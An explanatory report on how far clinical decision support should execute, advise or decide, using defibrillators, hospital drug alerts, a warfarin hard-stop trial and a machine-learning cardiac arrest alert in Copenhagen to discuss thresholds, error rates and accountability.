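# Should automated decision support execute or decide? Triage, clinical alerts and human accountability

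## What it means for a machine to execute, advise or decide

Clinical decision support is software that uses information about a patient to help determine their care. Hospitals use it to check drug orders and flag patients who are getting worse, ambulance services to rank emergency calls, and screening programmes to sort scans. Much of this work is triage, which means sorting patients by urgency when staff cannot treat everyone at once. Some of the software only carries out what a person has already told it to do. Other software produces an uncertain judgement about the patient, which either waits for a person's approval or takes effect without it. Clinicians, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much judgement to hand over to software and who should be accountable when it goes wrong.

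The automated external defibrillator (AED), which gives an electric shock to a person in cardiac arrest, is a simple example of these roles. Airports, schools and government buildings keep AEDs that people with minimal training can use. A shock helps only if the heart is in one of a few abnormal rhythms, chiefly ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers without pumping. It does not restart a heart that has no electrical activity. So a person or a machine has to read the rhythm before giving a shock.

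The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices in the United States, describes two kinds in *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*. A semi-automated AED analyses the heart's rhythm and, if a shock is needed, prompts the user to press a button. A fully automated AED also analyses the rhythm but delivers the shock without any action by the user. In the FDA's step-by-step account, the user switches the device on, sticks two pads with sensors to the patient's chest and follows the voice prompts, while a processor works out whether the heart needs a shock.

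A passer-by using the button model at a railway station cannot read a heart trace and has no second opinion to weigh against the prompt, so pressing the button is carrying out an instruction. In substance, the machine decides and the person executes, even though the person releases the current.

The FDA's file on one model, *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, instead gives the official definition, under which a semi-automated AED "advises the user to deliver the shock". This is formally correct because the passer-by could refuse, but the passer-by has no basis for refusing. The word "advises" also does not cover the software's judgement that there is no shockable rhythm. In that case the software gives no prompt to shock, so the user has nothing to accept or reject.

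The software can be wrong in the other direction too. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) examines the recording from a 47-year-old man's cardiac arrest. The AED at first correctly identified a rhythm that a shock would not help. Then the man's slow heartbeats paused, the software mistook the small remaining waves from the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation, and he received a shock. Identifying the error required specialists to examine the trace.

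In this report, a machine executes when it carries out an instruction or fixed rule that a person has already settled. An infusion pump, for example, executes when it delivers the hourly dose a nurse has entered. A machine advises when it gives a judgement on a case that a person must accept or reject before anything happens. It decides when its judgement on a case takes effect without a person approving that case. These verbs describe what happens to the machine's output and do not imply that it wants or intends anything.

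An AED does more than execute, even though it follows rules that its engineers wrote, because applying those rules requires settling a question of fact about the patient. To follow the rule "shock if the rhythm is ventricular fibrillation", the software has to classify the patient's heart rhythm from a noisy signal, and it can get this wrong. A pump set to give five millilitres an hour can break down, but it cannot make this kind of error because its instruction leaves nothing about the patient to find out.

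The same device can also play different roles for different users. If the button model displays the trace, a paramedic who can read it really accepts the device's advice by pressing the button.

### Two ways of grading automation

The best-known early scale of automation, which goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, predates the current wave of medical AI and has ten levels. As *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes it, the user has full control at level 1, and at level 10 the machine acts without informing the user. At level 5 the machine carries out its preferred action only if the user approves. At level 6 the user has a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. If the user is too busy to respond, the action therefore goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

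A single scale from manual to automatic cannot show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree. In a semi-automated AED, the electrodes gather the signal, the processor classifies it and selects "shock", and a person delivers the shock. With an infusion pump, a person does the first three steps and the machine does the fourth. Both are "partly automated", although the machine does different steps in each. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. For example, a passer-by using an AED has to obey its prompts quickly, a task that did not exist before the machine.

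A more recent scale is specific to clinical software. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that appeared in November 2026, propose five levels. A patient with a low potassium reading can serve to illustrate them:

| Level | Name | What the software might do about low potassium |
|---|---|---|
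| A0 | Informational support | Display the result beside the normal range |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a potassium supplement |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the prescription, which goes out only when a doctor signs it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Issue the prescription itself, within limits on dose and type of patient |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the potassium level over weeks and revise the plan as results arrive |

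Two boundaries matter most. Liu and Liu call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a doctor who agrees with the recommendation still has to write the order, and may notice while writing it that something is wrong. At A2, the order is ready and one click releases it, so Liu and Liu require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. People still set the limits, but beforehand and for a whole class of patients. In the terms defined above, software advises at A1 and A2 and decides at A3 and A4.

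A semi-automated AED fits A2 in that the device prepares the shock and a human releases it. When the human is a passer-by, the authorisation is explicit and specific to the case, but hardly informed. If authorisation must be informed, the device is closer to A3 in that setting.

Liu and Liu classify a task and an action within a particular workflow, not a whole product. This seems right, since one product can operate at several levels on the same day. For example, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose an AI system that acts alone on a defined subset of cases and supports a clinician on the rest. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, an article on European data protection law, describes a similar category of "partially automated" systems, which fall between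 assisting systems and full automation. These systems make the medical decision but ask for human input in certain instances.

Nobody has yet shown that the A0 to A4 scale works in practice. Liu and Liu offer it as a proposal and say that independent studies must still test, among other things, whether different assessors would put the same system at the same level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* sets out one competing scale, which starts with a level for purely passive tools and separates software that marks up an X-ray from software that recommends a treatment. A useful feature of Liu and Liu's scale is that more autonomy is optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task.

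A machine's authority should depend on more than its accuracy. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion article about machines that act physically on patients, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that it should depend on how recoverable a failure is: whether someone can detect it, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and limit its consequences. A pharmacist can cancel a mistaken prescription before the patient takes the drug, but nobody can undo a shock from an automated external defibrillator (AED). By this test alone, an AED would get very little authority, yet there is a strong case for giving it a lot, because the harm from waiting for a cardiologist is also irreversible. The test therefore has to cover failures to act as well as actions.

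Sharing this work between people and machines creates two hazards. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine missed. This is a risk in A2 in particular, where a person can start signing without reviewing and nobody notices. The second is an accountability gap, a harm for which no person or organisation can fairly or practically be held accountable. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a non-binding framework from the association, a professional body of US physicians, for AI that performs clinical functions. Under the framework, providers should assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By these criteria, the passer-by who obeyed a wrong prompt bears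 little accountability, and the question becomes whether those who built, tested, bought or maintained the device are accountable.

### How often the judgement is right

Handing a judgement to a machine makes sense only if the machine makes it well enough, and a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to that. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children outside hospital, compared the software's assessment of 1,600 strips of heart trace with the rhythm each strip showed.

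| | Shockable rhythm | Non-shockable rhythm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advised a shock | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Software advised no shock | 9 | 1,512 | 1,521 |
| Total | 85 | 1,515 | 1,600 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or alert detects. Here it is 76 out of 85, or 89%. Specificity is the share of non-cases for which the test correctly gives no alert, 1,512 out of 1,515, or 99.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases, 76 out of 79, or 96%. A device that never advised a shock would have been right on 1,515 of the 1,600 strips, about 95%, but would have missed all 85 true cases.

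Even the sensitivity figure is an average across different heart rhythms. The software missed 2 of the 73 strips with ordinary ventricular fibrillation. The other 7 misses were among the 12 strips that showed either a very fine form of fibrillation or a rapid ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers). Twelve strips are too few to give a precise miss rate, but a buyer would want to know which rhythms the software missed most often.

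Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, which matters for every alert system. In the table, about 5% of strips were shockable. If software with the same sensitivity and specificity were used on 100,000 people, of whom only 100 had a shockable rhythm, it would catch about 89 of them and raise about 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in three would be right. An AED avoids this problem because people attach it to someone who has already collapsed, whereas an alert that runs on every patient in a hospital has no such filter.

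Someone has to decide which error rates are acceptable before an AED is used on any patient. *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms in Automated External Defibrillators* gives the American Heart Association's targets as sensitivity above 90% for shockable rhythms, and specificity above 95% for non-shockable rhythms and above 99% for normal ones. The standard therefore allows nearly one in ten shockable rhythms to be missed, but fewer than one in a hundred normal rhythms to be shocked. It applies to clean recordings of a single rhythm, which are not always available in a rescue. More recent software can work in rougher conditions. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* found a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% for a device that reads the rhythm during chest compressions.

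### When a probability is high enough to act on

Many decision support systems estimate a probability. Someone must then choose the alert threshold, which is the estimated probability above which the system raises an alert or acts. The rule for choosing it follows from a short derivation.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Count the harm of a false alarm as 1 and the harm of a miss as R, so that R is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the system acts, it does harm only when the patient does not have the condition, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × 1. If it stays silent, it does harm only when the patient does have it, and the expected harm is p × R. Acting is better when

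p × R > 1 − p

which rearranges to p × (1 + R) > 1, and so to

p > 1/(1 + R).

In medicine this is called the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced for treatment decisions. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and H is what a patient without the disease loses from it. B/H therefore corresponds to R.

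*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests or prediction models* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which treats a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, since 1/(1 + 19) is 1/20. Suppose an ambulance service's software gives a certain kind of call a 10% probability of cardiac arrest. If one medical director sets R, the harm of a missed arrest relative to a false alarm, at 19, the threshold is 5% and the alert sounds. If another sets R at 4, the threshold is 20% and the same call triggers no alert. Out of 1,000 such calls, 100 would be arrests. Alerting on all of them would cause 900 false alarms, or 900 units of harm on either director's scale. Alerting on none would miss the 100 arrests, which would be 1,900 units of harm on the first director's scale and 400 on the second's. Both directors calculate correctly and agree on every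 fact about the callers, but they disagree about how much worse a missed arrest is than a false alarm.

The difference between them is a value judgement about how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid one missed arrest. Someone makes that judgement before the first call comes in, even if they never think about R, because setting the threshold at 5% sets R at 19. A machine that decides individual cases is therefore still executing somebody's priorities, and the person approving a single alert may never learn whose priorities they are.

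R, the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a needless treatment, differs widely between treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lesion in the lung. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for the lesion. A threshold of 95% corresponds to an R of 1/19, so a needless treatment counts as 19 times worse than a miss.

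The rule assumes that no further test is available and that the harm of an outcome does not depend on how probable the disease is. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the second assumption often fails, because doctors define many diseases by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. For a patient who has had one blood clot and is considering whether to stay on an anticoagulant, they take the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of another clot, equal to the harm of the treatment divided by the proportion of clots it prevents. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots (figures chosen for illustration), treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 2.5%. For a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold rises to 5%. R, or its equivalent, can therefore differ between patients in the same hospital,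 and a single threshold for the whole hospital will be wrong for some of them.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Ambiguity, in a broad sense, means that the facts, their probabilities or the right priorities are unsettled when a choice must be made. The threshold rule helps to distinguish these three kinds of ambiguity because each affects a different part of the rule.

Missing facts are those that someone could find out with more time or a better view. For example, a caller may be unable to tell whether the man on the floor is breathing, or a nurse may not know which drugs a patient took that morning. The system can still estimate p from the facts it has, and p will change when the missing fact is known. If the patient can wait, the remedy is another question or test.

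When the probabilities are unknown, p itself is unreliable. A new disease has no track record, and software that learned from one hospital's patients may give badly wrong estimates at another. The screen still shows a figure such as 12%, and the reader can't tell from it whether the estimate is based on thousands of similar patients or almost none. To check the figure, someone has to follow up many patients with that score and see whether about 12 in 100 of them had the condition. Asking this patient more questions does not help much.

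Disagreement about priorities concerns R, and it can persist even when everyone knows all the facts and the odds. Suppose two patients need the only free ambulance. One is more likely to die without it, and the other is younger and has more years of life to lose. Better sensors and larger data sets would improve the estimates for both patients, but they can't determine how to weigh years of life against risk of death. A person or institution has to choose that weighting before software can apply it.

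## Drug orders and drug alerts in hospitals

In 2013 a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times his usual dose of an antibiotic. The order was for a drug he already took, so it should have involved almost no ambiguity. The hospital's machines carried it out exactly as it stood in the computer. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

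### The overdose in San Francisco

The boy, Pablo Garcia, had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and had come in for a colonoscopy. As part of his long-term treatment, he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day, as Wachter explains in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, traces the mistake to the units on the order screen. Doctors could enter a child's dose either as a total in milligrams or as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked the junior doctor to change her first order so that the dose would be 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen kept the unit from the last entry, milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight.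 The order came to 38.5 tablets of 160 mg each, which implies that he weighed about 38.5 kg.

The software did this sum correctly and made no judgement about the boy. It is still a poor example of software executing a doctor's decision, because the doctor chose only the number and a default setting supplied the unit. She could have stopped the error by reading the unit beside the number. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports a talk in which Wachter said that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit. He added that a handwritten order would have named the drug, the number of pills and how often to give them, which leaves no unit to get wrong.

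The software then showed one advisory alert to the doctor and another to the pharmacist. Both dismissed their alerts, though either could have stopped the order. This was the only stage at which any machine checked the dose itself. The pharmacist was working with three colleagues in a room that Wachter compares to a camper van, and alerts came up on almost every other drug. According to Seegert, the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one, so the alert for a 39-fold overdose did not stand out from the routine warnings.

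The order then went to a $7 million packing robot, which packed the tablets. In earlier years a pharmacy technician would have poured them from a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on, a check the robot did not have.

Such robots do prevent a different kind of mistake. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* reports that after a hospital introduced one, dispensing errors fell from 0.204% of prescribed medicines to 0.044%, and wrong quantities fell from 0.107% to 0.028%. But a quantity counts as wrong here when it differs from the prescription, so by this measure the San Francisco robot made no error.

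The last check took place at the bedside. Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months, was covering an unfamiliar ward. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, but decided against it because the head nurse was busy. Instead, she scanned the bar code on the first tablet. The scanner compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer. Wachter told Lean Blog that its job is to "defend the order". It confirmed that the tablet matched the order and showed that 38 more were needed.

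Levitt took this as evidence that the dose was right, but it showed only that the tablets matched the order. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order. She seemed to have several confirmations, but the robot's packets and the scanner's reading both came from the same faulty entry, so neither was an independent check on it. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother, Salber notes, had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object.

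He swallowed them all. Some hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, and he spent about an extra week in intensive care before recovering. UCSF fired nobody and later changed both the software and its own procedures. Wachter wants hospitals to adopt a "stop the line" culture, in which any staff member can halt a process they doubt without being penalized. Levitt had the power to refuse the order, but she was new to the ward and did not feel she had permission to delay things.

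In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and recalls prescriptions that nobody could read. He does not conclude that hospitals should go back to paper, but he complains that they expected the technology to catch errors like this one, and it helped produce one instead.

### How often clinicians dismiss drug alerts

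The two dismissed alerts in San Francisco were typical. Clinicians override most drug alerts, rejecting the warning and going ahead with the order. One explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention after many false or unimportant alerts. Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that each month physicians got 30,000 to 40,000 drug interaction alerts and monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produced 2.5 million alerts.

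The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* includes some of the older override rates. At two large academic medical centres, the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In another study, physicians at two university hospitals overrode 2,280 of 2,455 drug alerts (93%).

More recent override rates are no lower. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Those hospitals' systems produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, published in July 2026, reports an override rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Pharmacists saw the largest share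 of these alerts.

These rates include correct overrides, such as when a doctor has already allowed for the interaction that an alert warns of, so they do not measure error. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were. Pharmaceutical Press, a publisher for pharmacists, cites a study of one emergency department in which only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and in most cases their response was appropriate.

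A careful doctor in that department would have overridden the 354 inappropriate alerts, or 93% of the total. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have overridden 100%, and so been right about the same 354 but missed all 28 that mattered. An observed rate of 95% could come from either kind of doctor on a different day. Someone has to review individual cases to tell them apart.

Reviewers in the Saudi study did this for 307 alerts. They most often found mistaken overrides among the drug allergy alerts, where a mistake can cause anything from hives to anaphylactic shock. In 37.7% of cases the clinician had recorded no reason for the override, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether anyone had considered the alert.

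Justified overrides can lead to mistaken ones. An alert can be accurate about a drug but irrelevant to the patient, and *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found many such alerts in a system whose content was mostly appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study from January 2026, describes how clinicians then override alerts out of habit, including the true warnings. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, Wachter argues that if someone misses an alert because there were 57 others that day, the harm should be attributed to the technology, although many people would not do so. This seems fair, since whoever configures the system chooses how many alerts it produces, and the doctor cannot change that during a shift.

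If the alerts are the problem, one remedy is to issue fewer, better ones. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts that appeared only when a patient's genes affected how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of alert fatigue. Acceptance was only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because the doctor could see that it had done no obvious harm.

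The other remedy is to make alerts harder to dismiss. But *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that when overriding a recommendation means extra paperwork or review, clinicians may follow it because that feels safer than using their own judgement. A randomised trial in Philadelphia had already tested a strong version of this remedy.

### A trial of an almost unavoidable alert

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied a drug interaction that most doctors would consider serious. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that the boy in San Francisco took, are much more likely to bleed.

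Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes three strengths of alert. A soft stop warns the clinician but lets the order through, while a hard stop blocks it. The trial used a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician certifies that the patient needs both drugs. The method of certifying this is deliberately inconvenient.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe randomly assigning 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group of 986, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about the combination, as was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group of 985, the prescriber saw an on-screen warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The prescriber could get round this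 by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Prescribers entered this reason for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the prescriber did not re-order the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
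| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not re-ordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug re-ordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

In the control group, "alerts" are orders that would have triggered the window. After adjustment for prescriber type and repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of re-ordering were 88% lower with the hard stop. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, apparently because people got used to the hard stop, though a gap between the groups remained at the end.

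The ten-minute measure favours the window over the telephone, because it misses any change of mind after a later call from the pharmacist. It also records only whether the prescriber gave up the order, so a doctor who abandoned an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success.

Each month the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the alert had delayed or stopped. They found four among the 52 patients with alerts in this group, or about one in thirteen. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment when it was appropriate. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

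The university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, nevertheless ended the trial early, in February 2007. At the outset, the board had instead been so sure the alert would work that it doubted whether withholding it from the control group was ethical, and it approved the trial only with monthly monitoring. Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that the board was in effect calling the hospital's usual care unethical.

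It is hard to say whether the board was right to stop the trial. Strom and Schinnar accept that the benefit of fewer joint prescriptions may or may not outweigh the delays, because nobody had compared how many patients in each group went on to bleed. The board knew of four delayed treatments but could not see any bleeds the alert had prevented. The trial does show that an alert can change prescribing a great deal and still put patients at risk, and that monthly monitoring was needed to discover this. Strom compares such software to a drug, which regulators expect to do more good than harm before doctors use it.

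### Where a hard stop belongs

The hard stop also executed rather than decided. It checked the patient's record for two drug names and applied a fixed rule, without the uncertain estimate that an alert predicting illness requires. The people who wrote the rule had judged in advance that the risk of bleeding outweighed the benefit of giving both drugs, except in one listed case or when the pharmacy allowed it by phone. In the terms of the threshold rule, they set one ratio of harms for nearly all patients, although a critically ill patient loses far more from a delay than a stable one does.

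The machines in San Francisco passed on a doctor's mistake about one patient. The software in Philadelphia applied a rule that was written before the patients arrived and had a gap in it. Adding a person at the end does not fix both problems in the same way, because Levitt needed a reason to stop an order that everything around her confirmed, while the Philadelphia prescribers needed a quick way to go ahead with an order that the software blocked.

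A hard stop would have suited the San Francisco case much better. Wachter compares an order for 39 tablets to a road sign giving a speed limit of 2,500 miles an hour. It is hard to think of a patient who would be hurt by blocking such a dose. Exceptions to the Philadelphia rule, however, are common. About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals still receive warfarin and the antibiotic together, according to Penn Medicine, and for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, this is the right treatment.

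Hospitals can therefore reserve blocks for orders that are almost never right. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study from August 2026, examined a system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the force of the alert is not the only reason for the gap. The study recommends mandatory alerts for contraindications (drugs a patient should not have) and reminders for low-risk problems. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole fits neither group well, because the combination is dangerous and sometimes necessary. After the trial, Penn's hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

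## Cardiac arrest alerts in the Copenhagen emergency call centre

Software that checks a patient's record for warfarin and an antibiotic only has to match two names. In an emergency call, some of the facts are missing, because the dispatcher cannot see the patient and depends on a caller who may be panicking or may not be in the same building as the patient.

A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest can send the right vehicles at once and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep some blood moving until help arrives. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which call-takers recognised about 79% of arrests, with a range from 46% to 98%. The obstacle studies mention most often is agonal breathing, a reflex gasping that occurs in 30%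 to 60% of arrests. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and they and the call-takers often mistake it for normal breathing.

### How the alert worked

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks' extra training. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a machine learning model that analysed calls as the dispatchers handled them.

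Every second during a call, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The alert was advisory, and the dispatcher was free to ignore it. Dispatchers who accepted it had instructions to immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle carrying a physician.

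Recalculating every second affects the error rate because a single crossing of the threshold is enough to trigger an alert. The calls in the trial lasted nearly seven minutes on average, which gave the model about 400 chances to cross it. A lower threshold would bring earlier alerts but also more false ones, so whoever sets it decides how to balance the two.

### What the trial found

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the centre received 226,130 calls. The model processed only 169,049 of them because the servers were overloaded and kept going down. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected arrests, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of these. In 2,581 calls the dispatcher saw the alert. In the other 2,661 the software only recorded when the alert would have appeared.

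The researchers then used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to find out which patients had had an arrest. They excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which CPR had begun before the call. This left 654 arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
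| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. The trial found no clear benefit, but it does not rule out a modest one.

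Across all the calls it processed, the model found more of the 1,110 confirmed arrests than the dispatchers did, with a sensitivity of 85.0% against 77.5%, or roughly 943 arrests against 860. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%. Because arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, that small gap had a large effect on the positive predictive value, which was 55.8% for the dispatchers but 17.8% for the model, so more than four in five of the model's alerts were false.

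The trial's design partly explains why a model with better sensitivity made so little difference. The researchers analysed only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of those. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had calculated their sample size for a larger difference, the 10 points that an earlier study had found between the model and the dispatchers working separately.

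The arrests that the model flags probably tend to be easier to recognise, since the dispatcher hears the same words. The harder ones include the 15% of arrests, about 166, that the model missed, for which dispatchers in neither group received an alert.

### What if the machine had decided?

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that 54 more arrests would have been caught if every alert had sent the full response automatically and dispatchers had remained free to send one without an alert. In 22 of these, the dispatcher had seen the alert and still not recognised the arrest. In the other 32, the alert had been suppressed for the trial.

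There were also 4,283 false alerts. In nearly two-thirds of them the patient got the full response anyway, so automatic dispatch would have changed nothing. In the other 1,519 it would have sent vehicles that the dispatcher had not sent. That is about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest, or roughly three a day across the city, and would have increased lights-and-sirens dispatches by 2.7%.

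Automatic dispatch would have changed the response to 1,573 calls, of which 54 (3.4%) were cardiac arrests. By the threshold rule, automatic dispatch is therefore justified if R, the harm of missing an arrest relative to that of sending a needless full response, is more than about 28, which many people would accept.

The positive predictive value of 17.8% is the wrong figure to use here because it includes hundreds of arrests that the dispatchers had recognised without the machine. Using it would make it seem that a miss need only be about five times worse than a false alarm.

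The 3.4% is also an average. Calls that barely cross the alert threshold are less likely to be arrests than calls well above it. A medical director who accepts 28 needless responses for each arrest might still raise the threshold, because there could be 100 needless responses for each arrest detected just above the current one. To find out, someone would have to repeat the calculation at several thresholds.

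The most important thing the sum leaves out is survival. Most people whose arrest a dispatcher recognises still die. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points (a figure chosen for illustration), 54 recognitions would save 2.7 lives, or one life for about every 560 extra responses. The sum also leaves out time, which counts in the alerts' favour. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers who obeyed them at once would have recognised the other 296 arrests an average of 20 seconds earlier, and callers could have spent that time doing compressions.

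The harm of a needless response also varies. It is small on a quiet night, but if the only available physician's car goes to someone who has fainted, another patient may die waiting for it. A single value of R for the whole year does not capture this variation, and deciding who should get the next ambulance is a separate problem.

Automatic dispatch would also have solved only part of the problem, because it sends vehicles, but a dispatcher who does not believe the alert will not tell the caller to start compressions.

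The trial did not test a design in which the alert sends the vehicles immediately and the dispatcher can call them back, which is the veto arrangement at level 6 of Sheridan's scale. A dispatcher can turn an ambulance round after thirty seconds but cannot undo a delay in sending it. This design therefore seems better than either ignoring most alerts or obeying all of them, provided that dispatchers cancel the false ones.

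In all these versions, the model can add a response but cannot withhold one. If it could also rule out an arrest, about 166 patients would have gone without the full response unless a person stepped in.

### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. It consists of 22 calls out of 318 and the finding that the alerts saved no time.

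False alarms may explain why dispatchers did not respond better to the alerts. Of the 2,581 alerts that dispatchers saw, 2,122 were false. The whole call centre received only about five alerts a day, far fewer than the drug alerts that hospital doctors click through, so the number of alerts is unlikely to have tired dispatchers. More plausibly, they learned that an alert was usually wrong. False alarms did not become rarer after the model had gone into use, when a 2023 follow-up by Blomberg and colleagues put the positive predictive value at 17.1%, as summarised by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*. It therefore remains unclear whether dispatchers would have responded better to a more selective model.

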